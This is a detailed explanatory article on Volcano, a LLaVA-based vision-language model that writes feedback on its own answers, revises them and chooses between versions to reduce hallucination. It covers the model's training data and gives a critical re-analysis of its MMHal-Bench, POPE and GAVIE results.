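# Volcano: a vision-language model that criticises and revises its own answers to reduce hallucination

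## What problem was Volcano built to solve, and where did the idea come from?

Volcano is a vision-language model, which means it takes an image and text as input and answers questions about the image. It is designed to reduce multimodal hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that do not match the image. Volcano answers a question, criticises its answer, uses the criticism to write a revised answer, and then chooses between the two versions. Seongyun Lee, Sue Hyun Park and Minjoon Seo of KAIST, a South Korean research university, built it with Yongrae Jo of LG AI Research. Lee, Park and colleagues first described the model in *Volcano* in November 2023, and the conference version followed in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The name is a pun on LLaVA, the family of open models the team built on.

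### How a LLaVA-type model answers a question

The first LLaVA appeared in April 2023, and LLaVA-1.5, Volcano's starting point, followed in October. Both have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model uses the result and the question to write the answer.

The encoder comes from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Volcano's version scales every image to 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each patch. The original design in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a single matrix W as the projector, so that H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines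 with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the resolution to 336 pixels, the most that any available CLIP encoder accepted. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

Vicuna writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer x₁, …, x_L is a product over its tokens:

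p(x₁, …, x_L | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Every factor includes the image and all the words written so far, but the formula doesn't fix how much each influences the next word. If the earlier words already make the next one likely, the image may hardly change the result.

For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues trained the projector alone on 595,000 images with captions, then the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses. They left the encoder unchanged throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this design a minimal template and credits most of its abilities to the second round of training. Importantly for Volcano, the encoder's output depends only on the image, so the language model receives the same 576 vectors whether the question is about the colour of a car or the number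 of pedestrians.

### Why answers depart from the picture

Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a fork on a table. A model asked what is on the table may list the plate, the fork and a knife. The knife is a multimodal hallucination. A model can also hallucinate an object's attributes, such as by calling a white plate blue, or the relations between objects. Unlike an invented fact about history, these errors can be checked by anyone who has the picture.

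Lee and colleagues build on two explanations, one of which concerns the image encoder. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) had LLaVA models describe 100 images in detail and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object. The count was 74 with a 224-pixel encoder and 64 with a 336-pixel encoder, at about the same caption length. Enlarging the language model from 7 to 33 billion parameters made no difference, with 82 such captions at both sizes. The improvement from the higher-resolution encoder is modest, but it suggests that the image side contributes to the problem.

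Zhai and colleagues trace hallucination to training. Captions in the training data mention objects that are tiny, half hidden or blurred, some of them hard even for people to find. When the encoder's vectors contain no information about such an object, the language model can only learn which other words usually appear with its name. Later it produces "knife" because the words "plate" and "fork" are there. They also found more hallucination with more training data, though their largest dataset trained the model to write captions about three times as long, which leaves more room for mistakes.

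The other explanation is that hallucination comes from the language model's habits. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined a description of a street scene that falsely mentioned at least 12 bicycles. They used gradients, which measure how much an output would shift if an input changed slightly, to estimate how much each token depended on the image and on the tokens before it. The image had very little influence when the model wrote "12", and the "1" depended mainly on the space before it. Lee and colleagues cite this as empirical proof that hallucinating models attend to earlier tokens more than to the image. However, the evidence is one visualised answer, and Wang and colleagues say only that the cause may be a chance association from training.

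They also have some broader evidence. When they let another model, mPLUG-Owl, write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 128, its hallucination rate rose from 33.1% to 37.0%, and invented details tended to appear late in the answer, where there is more text to continue from. But their automatic judge agreed with human labels only 61% of the time, so a four-point gap is weak evidence.

Researchers were still debating the two causes in 2026, often using LLaVA-1.5 as the test case. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, blame the language model. In one of their examples, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5 says there are seven whether or not it receives the picture. They also gave the model questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image, and compared its answer probabilities with and without the image. The image changed those probabilities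 more when LLaVA-1.5 was right (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.20, where zero means no change) than when it was wrong (0.46). That fits a model relying on language habits, although image vectors that carried no useful detail would produce the same pattern.

To show that the encoder was not at fault, Ren and colleagues took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong and used CLIP alone to judge whether the object was present. CLIP was right 83% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the precision and recall they report (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so always answering "present" would have done nearly as well. The same figures imply that CLIP correctly rejected only about one in seven of the absent objects. The test therefore doesn't show that the encoder is blameless when a model reports absent objects,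 such as the knife on the table.

In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of visual quality directly. Adding noise, shrinking the image or using a weaker encoder cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, while a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. The quality of the visual features therefore affects hallucination, but more than 13% of answers were still wrong with the stronger encoder. The balance between the effects of visual quality and language priors may also vary with the kind of detail. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) compared how strongly a word attracts a "yes" without any image with how often models wrongly confirm it. It found a moderate correlation for colour words (0.42) and practically none for materials (0.03).

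The two explanations are compatible, and Zhai and colleagues' account includes both, with the encoder missing something and word associations filling the gap. The difference matters for a method like Volcano's because a second attempt can use evidence that the first answer neglected, but only if the encoder captured that evidence in its vectors.

### Self-criticism in text-only models

The idea of having a model revise its own answer came from text-only language models. Lee and colleagues name several systems as inspiration, including Self-Refine and SelFee, both from 2023.

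Self-Refine uses one model in three roles, with a different prompt for each. The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and uses that feedback to revise it. It then repeats the feedback and revision steps on the latest answer, stopping after a set number of rounds or when the answer no longer improves. The model's weights don't change, so *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a technique that uses extra computation for answering instead of training.

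That approach depends on a model good enough to criticise on request. SelFee was an attempt to train smaller models to do the same. It is Volcano's closest relative, and Yongrae Jo and Minjoon Seo worked on both. In *SelFee*, Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) collected instructions and had ChatGPT answer each one, comment on its answer, say whether it needed revision and, if so, revise it, repeating this until it called for no more changes. For sources with known correct answers, such as mathematics problems, ChatGPT was given the correct answer when it wrote the feedback. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model, at 7 and 13 billion parameters on 178,000 examples. The resulting models write the answer, feedback and revision in one go.

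SelFee did best when Ye and colleagues forced it to make at least three revisions. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 101.4 relative to ChatGPT, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 98.2 when left to decide whether to revise. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 80 questions, and Ye and colleagues advise readers to treat the comparison with caution. They also found that forcing ChatGPT to revise an answer it had judged finished made the answer worse. Volcano addresses this risk by making a final choice between versions.

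An older procedure, Constitutional AI, uses the same sequence of criticism and revision for a different purpose. Lee and colleagues do not cite it, so it is better to treat it as a precedent than as a source of their idea. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They gave a helpful model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, then asked it to criticise and rewrite what it had said. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt, each guided by a principle picked at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, before a second phase of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data leaves out the criticisms, so the new model learns to give the improved response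 directly and users don't have to wait for rounds of revision.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the criticism was needed by asking models to revise their answers without criticising them first. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a criticism first, but large models showed no noticeable difference. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet the revisions were usually still improvements. An improved answer therefore doesn't prove that the criticism behind it was correct, including when the criticism is supposed to describe a picture.

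| Method | Who writes the criticism | Training of weights | When the loop runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The answering model, on request | None | At answer time |
| SelFee | The answering model, after learning from ChatGPT's feedback | Yes | At answer time |
| Constitutional AI, first phase | A helpful model, following a written principle | Yes, on the revised responses | While making training data |
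| Volcano | The answering model, after learning from feedback by GPT-3.5 | Yes | At answer time |

On these three points Volcano is SelFee over again. What it adds is the image.

### A critic that has the picture

A text-only critic can use only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. If the answer gives a wrong date and the critic learned the same wrong date, rereading is unlikely to help. SelFee fits this pattern. It stayed weak on factual questions and mathematics despite revising its answers, and its developers concluded that it needed a better base model.

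Volcano receives the image again when it writes its feedback. Lee and colleagues expect this feedback to return to the visual features, bring out details that the first answer missed, and identify the words that need correcting. In the table example, the first question was open-ended, and "knife" was an easy word to add after "fork". Feedback on the finished answer can address the narrower question of whether there is a knife, and the revision can then draw on a written statement that there is none.

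The Volcano paper also argues that feedback can help even when the encoder has represented the image imprecisely. This is harder to accept, because the language model receives the same 576 image vectors after a criticism, and only the text around them changes. Any gain has to come from better use of the information already in those vectors.

Later work on other vision-language models suggests that they may hold useful visual information that their answers don't reflect. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks and could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the language model's middle layers, where it still had little effect on the output. Language models can also compensate for some poor visual input. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers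 stopped image patches from exchanging information inside a CLIP encoder, and the language model largely made up for the loss in identifying parts of objects. Neither experiment involved written feedback, so they make the hypothesis plausible but don't test it.

The hypothesis also has a difficulty, because Volcano writes its feedback from both the image and its first answer. If Wang and colleagues are right that earlier words can draw a model away from the image, a first answer that mentions a knife makes the feedback more likely to mention one too.

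## How does Volcano criticise and revise an answer, and how was it trained?

One model with a single set of weights carries out every step in Volcano, and only the text that accompanies the image changes from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm. If M is the model, I the image and Q the question, the first call produces an answer R:

R = M(I, Q)

Up to three rounds follow, each with three more calls:

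F = M(I, Q, R)

R′ = M(I, Q, R, F)

D = M(I, Q, R, R′)

F is the feedback, R′ is the revision, and D is whichever of the two answers the model prefers. If it prefers the revision, R′ becomes the new R and another round begins. If it prefers the current answer, the loop stops and the user gets R. The loop also ends after the third round, even if the model prefers the revision.

### What the model receives at each step

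The model receives the image vectors and the question in every call, and it receives nothing else when it writes the first answer. The feedback prompt is "Generate the feedback given initial answer referring to question and image", followed by the question and the current answer. The revision prompt is "Adjust the initial response considering the feedback and image", followed by the question, the current answer and the feedback. In the decision stage, the model receives the question, the two answers labelled A and B, and the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly", and it replies with one letter.

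Lee and colleagues' code repository shows the decision prompt without the question. This may only be an abbreviation, since a choice between "red" and "silver" makes little sense unless the model knows the question. The evaluation code would show which form they used.

In the decision stage, Volcano compares the original and revised answers with the picture, without using the feedback. This is a useful safeguard because false criticism can influence the choice only through the revision. However, a correct observation is also lost unless the revision includes it. Feedback doesn't carry over to the next round either, because each round starts from the chosen answer alone.

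The model must also accept or reject each revision as a whole. If a revised description of the table removes an invented knife but adds an invented spoon, the model cannot keep only the first change.

Lee and colleagues shuffle the two options because a language model comparing two texts may favour one position regardless of content. If the current answer were always option A, a model with a strong bias towards A would reject every revision, while one with a strong bias towards B would accept every revision, good or bad. With a random order, the bias still causes wrong choices, but it favours the old and new answers equally often. Comparing the answers in both orders would expose a choice that depended on position, but it would require a fourth call per round.

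By default, Volcano uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the shuffle is the only source of randomness. If Volcano rejected a revision and tried again, it would write the same feedback and the same revision from the same inputs. Stopping after a rejection therefore loses very little, since only a new shuffle could change the outcome.

### The silver pot

The paper's main worked example comes from MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions about images whose answers GPT-4 scores from 0 to 5. The picture shows a silver pot containing red berries, and the question is what colour the pot is. Volcano's first answer is red, the colour of the berries.

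In the second call, the model receives the picture, the question and the answer "red", and generates feedback that makes clear the pot is silver. In the third, it receives this feedback as well and corrects the colour. In the fourth, Volcano compares the two answers and chooses the revision, which becomes the current answer for a new round. Volcano can stop early only when it chooses the current answer over a further revision, so this question takes at least seven calls, even though the answer was correct after three.

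The pot example shows how Volcano can correct an answer, but it may not reflect the model's normal settings. *Reproducing visualization of attention to image features* (2024), the team's instructions for recreating the example, includes a command that samples tokens at random and uses a special prompt to constrain the output format. The default procedure does neither, so someone who runs Volcano with greedy decoding and the standard prompts may get a different result. Lee and colleagues also use the example to study which parts of the image the model attends to while it writes feedback.

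### Running cost

With k rounds, Volcano makes 1 + 3k calls. It makes four if it keeps its first answer after the first round, seven if it stops after two rounds, and ten at most. Every answer goes through at least one round, so even a correct first answer takes at least four calls.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about two to three times as long as a direct answer, a smaller delay than those numbers imply. One reason is that much of a language model's running time goes to generating tokens, and the decision stage generates only a letter. The estimate also suggests that the loop usually ends early, since three full rounds would require three pieces of feedback and three revisions on top of the first answer.

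Lee and colleagues say the decision stage saves time by letting the loop stop. It also discards revisions that make the answer worse, and Volcano scored worse in their tests without this stage.

### Teaching a model to criticise pictures

Training Volcano in this procedure required examples of flawed answers with criticisms and corrections. Lee and colleagues started from LLaVA-SFT-127k, a dataset of conversations about images that includes reference answers. They used only the first question in each conversation, so no example depended on earlier dialogue. They generated the initial answers with LLaVA-SFT+ 7B, another open model in the LLaVA family.

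OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo generated the feedback. It could not process images, so Lee and colleagues gave it image captions and details of the objects in the picture, along with the question, the initial answer and the reference answer. When the dataset had no object details for an image, they supplied only the caption. They did not use an object detector to add the missing details, because its mistakes would have passed into the feedback.

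This substitute limits what the critic can check. If a caption mentions a pot of berries but not their colour, GPT-3.5 can correct the colour only by taking it from the reference answer. It also can't confirm a true detail that nobody recorded, and may criticise an answer for including one.

Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to explain in detail why the answer was imperfect and how to improve it, without simply copying the answer. GPT-3.5 was also to accept synonyms and paraphrases, so that an answer wouldn't count as hallucinated just for being worded differently from the reference. The instructions asked for feedback "only if feedback is needed", but their description of good feedback assumes that something is wrong. A model trained on such examples may tend to find fault with correct answers too. SelFee's training data included explicit judgements from ChatGPT on whether an answer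 needed revision. Volcano leaves that judgement to the decision stage, after it has written a revision.

No model wrote the target revisions. Lee and colleagues simply used the dataset's reference answer, which I'll call A here only in the formula below. Each question then provides two training examples, with the input on the left and the text to be learned on the right:

(I, Q, R) → F

(I, Q, R, F) → A

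Criticising and revising an answer both take the same form as any other instruction about an image, so Volcano needed no new components. Training raises the probability of each target token given the input and the tokens before it, as in the formula for LLaVA's answers.

Using the reference answer takes little work and avoids training the model on another model's faulty corrections. But every revision in the training data then ends in the reference answer, and the feedback came from a critic with access to that answer. Volcano therefore had little opportunity to learn when to ignore bad feedback, although in use it has to revise in response to its own feedback, which may be wrong.

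### The reference answer as a leak

Lee and colleagues recognised the risk that GPT-3.5 might rely on the reference answer it was shown instead of the image details. Volcano, by contrast, has no reference answer when it writes feedback for a user.

If the caption doesn't mention the pot's colour but the reference answer is "silver", GPT-3.5 can still write that the pot is silver and not red. Volcano then learns to produce that sentence from the picture and the wrong answer. This is good training if the image vectors show a silver pot, because it teaches the model to use what is there. Otherwise, the model learns to state a colour that the vectors don't show. Zhai and colleagues described how training on captions can lead to hallucination in the same way, except that here the invented detail would appear in a correction.

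The leak could also affect revision. When the feedback already contains the reference answer, the model can produce the training target by copying from the feedback, without using the image. That would encourage it to trust feedback too much.

To reduce the risk, Lee and colleagues directed GPT-3.5 towards the captions and object details with a line in the prompt, "The feedback should consider the image contents and object information". This is a weak safeguard because it doesn't forbid using the reference answer, which appears just before the space for feedback. A stricter method would withhold the reference answer while GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback, then use the answer to filter out mistaken criticisms. That would lose examples whose captions were too sparse to reveal the error.

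Later researchers have tried other ways of making training data for critics. *Critic-V* (Zhang, 2025) describes a separate critic model that learns by comparing deliberately degraded answers with the correct originals. Its training also uses a reward based on the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Because the errors are planted, the developer knows what the critic should find. Volcano's examples are useful for a different reason, which is that they contain mistakes a vision-language model made on its own.

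Those mistakes, however, came from LLaVA-SFT+ 7B, which has a hallucination rate of 67% on MMHal-Bench (the share of answers that GPT-4 scored below 3), compared with 55% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Volcano therefore learned to criticise a weaker model's answers and then had to criticise its own. This training should transfer well to errors that both models make. It may help less when Volcano has misread the image, since it may misread it again when it writes the feedback. SelFee had a similar mismatch, because its training answers came from ChatGPT.

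### Training mix and settings

According to KAIST AI's *volcano-7b*, the model card for the smaller version, the team added 274,000 feedback and revision items to the data behind LLaVA-1.5:

| Training data | Items |
|---|---|
| Images with captions, for connecting the encoder to the language model | 558,000 |
| Instructions and responses about images, generated by GPT | 158,000 |
| Questions about images from academic datasets | 450,000 |
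| Conversations from ShareGPT | 40,000 |
| Volcano's feedback and revision data | 274,000 |

The three middle rows roughly match the 665,000-item instruction set that Lee and colleagues name in the paper. Feedback and revision therefore make up about 29% of the main fine-tuning data, and the rest maintains the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

Lee and colleagues trained Volcano for one pass through the 939,000 items in batches of 128, or about 7,300 updates. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 during the first 3% of training and then fell along a cosine curve. The maximum length was 2,048 tokens. On eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, training took 15 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model, or 120 and 240 GPU-hours. These figures don't include generating the initial answers or GPT-3.5's feedback.

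Lee and colleagues explain how they made the feedback and revision examples, but they describe none for the decision stage, in which the model chooses between two answers. They adapted the decision prompt from LLaVA-1.5, so Volcano probably relies on a general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. That ability is better suited to choosing between "red" and "silver" than between two long descriptions with different mistakes.

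The item count leaves some doubt. Two examples for each of 127,000 questions would give 254,000 items, 20,000 fewer than the model card lists. The dataset's name may give only its approximate size, or the extra items may be of a kind the paper doesn't describe. Inspecting the released training file would show whether any items are decisions.

### Released models and the question of the starting point

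The team released the first version of the model and its training data on 14 November 2023. They added the code for training and running Volcano on 29 March 2024 and the code for their attention analysis a week later. The repository includes commands for running the 13-billion-parameter model on three hallucination benchmarks, MMHal-Bench, POPE and GAVIE. KAIST AI still hosted the smaller model in August 2026, but version 5 of the Transformers software library no longer supports the simplest way of running it, so users have to load the model directly or install an older version of the library.

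The published descriptions conflict on which model the team trained. Lee and colleagues name LLaVA-1.5 as the backbone in the paper, but KAIST AI's model card lists the starting point as Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model. The repository doesn't resolve the conflict. Its training command starts from Vicuna, but seems to be for the preliminary round that connects the encoder to the language model, because it tunes the projector at a learning rate of 0.001, 50 times the rate in the paper. The commands for running Volcano specify LLaVA-1.5 as the base.

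Vicuna seems the more likely starting point, because the model card lists the 558,000 captioned images for that preliminary round, and the team would not have needed them again if it had started from a finished LLaVA-1.5. If the team started from Vicuna, Volcano and LLaVA-1.5 had much the same training apart from the 274,000 new items, so the benchmark comparison between them is fairly well controlled. If it continued from LLaVA-1.5, Volcano was trained on the older instruction data twice, and some of its improvement could come from the repetition.

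## How much did hallucination fall, and which part of the method did it?

Volcano hallucinated less than LLaVA-1.5 on MMHal-Bench and scored higher on two other hallucination benchmarks, POPE and GAVIE. The gains are small, and on POPE it reported absent objects more often than LLaVA-1.5. In the table below, the POPE and MMBench rows are averages recalculated from the Volcano paper's appendix, because its main tables don't compare like with like.

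| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Volcano 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Volcano 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 55% | 49% | 52% | 48% |
| MMHal-Bench, score out of 5 | 2.42 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.64 |
| POPE, accuracy | 86.9% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| GAVIE, accuracy out of 10 | 6.42 | 6.52 | 6.80 | 6.94 |
| GAVIE, relevancy out of 10 | 8.20 | 8.40 | 8.47 | 8.72 |
| MMBench, mean of six categories | 59.9 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
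| MM-Vet, total out of 100 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 36.1 | 38.0 |

### MMHal-Bench: six questions out of 96

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. It has 12 questions in each of eight categories, including counting, relations between objects, and "adversarial" questions about something absent from the picture. They designed the questions to make the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so hallucination rates on it are probably higher than in ordinary use.

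GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the images, by comparing each answer with a human-written reference and a list of what the image contains. When Sun and colleagues checked its verdicts on two models, 94% matched human judgments. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

Out of 96 questions, the smaller model's fall from 55% to 49% means about 47 hallucinated answers instead of 53, and the larger model's fall means about 46 instead of 50. With so few questions, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is about 7 points, which is larger than either gain.

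A paired test would be fairer, because both models answered the same questions. It counts only the questions where one model hallucinated and the other didn't. At 7 billion parameters, Volcano's net gain of six would be significant at the usual 5% level only if Volcano had fixed six answers and spoiled none. With seven fixed and one spoiled, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. At 13 billion, the net gain of four wouldn't be significant even if Volcano had spoiled none. A test on the full scores might be more sensitive, but it would need the score for every question.

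Volcano got worse at counting at both sizes. Its average score on the 12 counting questions fell from 2.50 to 1.75 for the smaller model and from 2.33 to 1.67 for the larger. The smaller model had a net gain of 18 points across the whole benchmark, 14 of which came from the adversarial questions, where its average rose from 1.25 to 2.42. The larger model's average on the same questions fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Only the relations, environment and miscellaneous categories improved at both sizes.

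Scores also vary between evaluations. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, retested LLaVA-1.5 and got hallucination rates of 57% and 54%, with scores of 2.22 and 2.30. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 lower than it had in the Volcano paper, which is more than Volcano's gain of 0.18. A change in the GPT-4 judge may explain the drop. Scores are therefore safer to compare within one team's evaluation than across papers.

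With that caution, Volcano's results still compare respectably with those of newer methods on the same base models. Lim and colleagues list a method called oDPO at 49% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. It trains the model to prefer faithful answers to hallucinated ones, so the model doesn't need to criticise or revise its answers when it responds. Their own method reached 53% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger, the latter worse than the unmodified LLaVA-1.5.

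### What the loop adds to the training

Lee and colleagues tested partial versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on MMHal-Bench to separate the effect of Volcano's extra training from that of its critique-and-revise loop. The last column converts the hallucination rates into numbers of questions.

| Version | Score | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.42 | 55% | 53 |
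| Volcano, first answer only | 2.45 | 52% | 50 |
| Volcano, revision without a decision | 2.33 | 56% | 54 |
| Volcano, at most one round | 2.54 | 51% | 49 |
| Volcano, at most two rounds | 2.58 | 50% | 48 |
| Volcano, at most three rounds | 2.60 | 49% | 47 |

Training alone accounts for three of the six questions gained, since Volcano's first answers were already better than LLaVA-1.5's, and the loop accounts for the other three. The loop looks more important by average score, where it contributes 0.15 of the 0.18 gain. The loop also raises the average answering time from 2.7 seconds to 5.8.

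Revision by itself made the answers worse. When Volcano always accepted its revision, it hallucinated on about 54 questions, four more than with its first answers and one more than LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination fell only when the model could reject a revision. Each later round reduced the count by about one question, too little to show that a second or third round is worthwhile.

The decision stage seems to choose better than chance. First answers scored 2.45, and the version without a decision stage scored 2.33. If that version made one revision per question, which the paper doesn't specify, picking at random between first answers and revisions would average about 2.39. Volcano scored 2.54 after one round. This fits Lee and colleagues' view that the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

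These tests don't isolate the effect of the written criticism. Even without feedback, a second answer might be better than the first on some questions and worse on others, so the decision stage could still improve results by choosing between them. Comparing a version without feedback to the full loop, much as Bai and colleagues did with text, would show what the feedback contributes.

The evidence on the effect of training has a similar gap, because the added data contained reference answers as well as feedback. Training a control model on the same questions and reference answers, without the feedback, would show whether learning to criticise improved the first answers or whether the extra reference answers were enough to improve them.

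### POPE and GAVIE

Lee and colleagues report results for these partial versions only on MMHal-Bench, so the paper doesn't show how much the loop contributed on the other benchmarks.

GAVIE covers a wider range of instructions. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built it from 1,000 instructions, some containing false claims about the picture. Without using a human reference answer, GPT-4 scores each response for accuracy and for relevancy, meaning how well it follows the instruction. Volcano's accuracy rose by only 0.10 and 0.14 points out of 10 at the two model sizes. Its relevancy rose by 0.20 and 0.25, so most of the gain in GAVIE's combined average has little to do with hallucination.

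POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), needs no GPT-4 judge. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects in the image and half about absent objects. The random split uses randomly chosen absent objects, the popular split uses those common across the dataset, and the adversarial split uses those that often appear alongside objects in the picture, such as a chair when the picture shows a table.

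The main table in the Volcano paper lists an accuracy of 86.1% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 88.2% for Volcano. But the appendix lists 88.2%, 87.3% and 85.2% for LLaVA-1.5 on the three splits, which average 86.9%. Volcano's gain is therefore 1.3 points instead of 2.1, and the same correction applies to the larger model. Liu and colleagues' own results for LLaVA-1.5 support the appendix. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, average 85.9 for the smaller model, which matches the appendix but not the 85.1 in the main table.

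The appendix also gives the share of questions each model answered with "yes". That makes it possible to calculate how often a model invented an object and how often it missed one. Let r be the share of present objects it confirmed and f its false-positive rate, the share of absent objects it confirmed. With equal numbers of present and absent objects:

share of "yes" = (r + f) / 2

accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

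Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

f = share of "yes" − accuracy + 0.5

| Model size and split | Absent objects confirmed: LLaVA-1.5 | Absent objects confirmed: Volcano | Present objects missed: LLaVA-1.5 | Present objects missed: Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, popular | 4.5% | 6.6% | 20.9% | 16.4% |
| 7B, adversarial | 8.8% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| 13B, popular | 3.9% | 6.4% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
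| 13B, adversarial | 7.8% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

Volcano invented more objects than LLaVA-1.5 in all four comparisons, but its accuracy was still higher because it missed fewer real ones. On POPE's popular split, the smaller Volcano wrongly confirmed about 99 of 1,500 absent objects, compared with 68 for LLaVA-1.5, and missed about 246 of 1,500 present ones, compared with 314. Both are errors about the picture, but POPE was designed to detect invented objects, and Volcano did worse on those.

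The table leaves out the random split because its figures don't fit an even balance of present and absent objects. All three splits use the same present objects, so LLaVA-1.5 should confirm the same share of them in each split. The formulas give 79.1% and 79.2% on the popular and adversarial splits but 80.1% on the random one. Volcano's share also varies slightly between splits, perhaps because it shuffles the options in the decision stage.

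LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "no", answering "yes" to only 42% of the popular questions. A model like that can gain accuracy just by saying "yes" more readily, without getting any better at telling present objects from absent ones. Signal detection theory has a measure for separating these two effects:

d′ = z(r) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If the model's evidence for present and absent objects follows two normal curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between them, and saying "yes" more readily doesn't change it. For the smaller model, d′ went from 2.51 to 2.48 on the popular split and from 2.17 to 2.21 on the adversarial split. For the larger model, it went from 2.56 to 2.46 and from 2.22 to 2.24. On this measure, Volcano was hardly any better at telling whether an object was there, and its gain came almost entirely from saying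 "yes" more readily.

The extra training, rather than the loop, could have caused this shift. When Sun and colleagues added yes/no questions from an existing dataset to the original LLaVA's training, its POPE F1 rose from 76.0 to 82.0. Volcano's feedback examples came from Sun and colleagues' data, though LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on questions of this kind. Running POPE on Volcano's first answers, before any revision, would show whether the training alone caused the shift.

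### Errors in POPE's labels

Volcano's gain on POPE depends on questions about objects labelled as present, and these labels are the least reliable. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. In one case, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle.

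In each split, about 140 of the 1,500 objects labelled as present aren't there, and about 207 more are debatable. Volcano was marked correct on between 54 and 68 more of these questions than LLaVA-1.5. In some of those cases, Volcano's "yes" may match a wrong label, and LLaVA-1.5 was right to say "no". Regrading both models' answers would show how many.

The corrections can change which model scores highest. Among the 17 newer models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, had the highest average F1 on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones. PaliGemma2-3B, which answered "yes" to only 41%, rose from fourteenth to fourth. Volcano answers "yes" more often than LLaVA-1.5, so its lead over that model might shrink on the corrected labels.

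The faulty labels also make old and new models look more alike than they are. Volcano's average F1 of 87.7 falls within the newer models' range of 85.7 to 90.1, but the best of the newer models reach about 94 with corrected labels. Much of the remaining error can come from the labels. *SpecLook* (2026), a study of a system that decides where in an image to look, examined 234 answers that were wrong according to POPE's original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and only 56 were still wrong.

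### Rival methods and the 24.9% figure

Lee and colleagues also compared Volcano with three earlier methods for reducing hallucination, again on MMHal-Bench. LURE uses a separately trained model to correct the objects mentioned in another model's answer. Woodpecker divides the correction among GPT-3.5, an object detector and a model that answers questions about images. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF with reinforcement learning. They had people compare 10,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict those preferences, and then trained the vision-language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

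The smaller Volcano model had a hallucination rate of 49%, compared with 58% for LURE and 54% for Woodpecker. Lee and colleagues conclude that specific feedback is crucial, because LURE and Woodpecker revise without first writing any. But LURE ran on MiniGPT-4, and Woodpecker also used different models from Volcano. Volcano's base model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 2.42 without correction, well above LURE's 1.90 and Woodpecker's 1.98, so most of Volcano's lead in score comes from starting with a stronger model.

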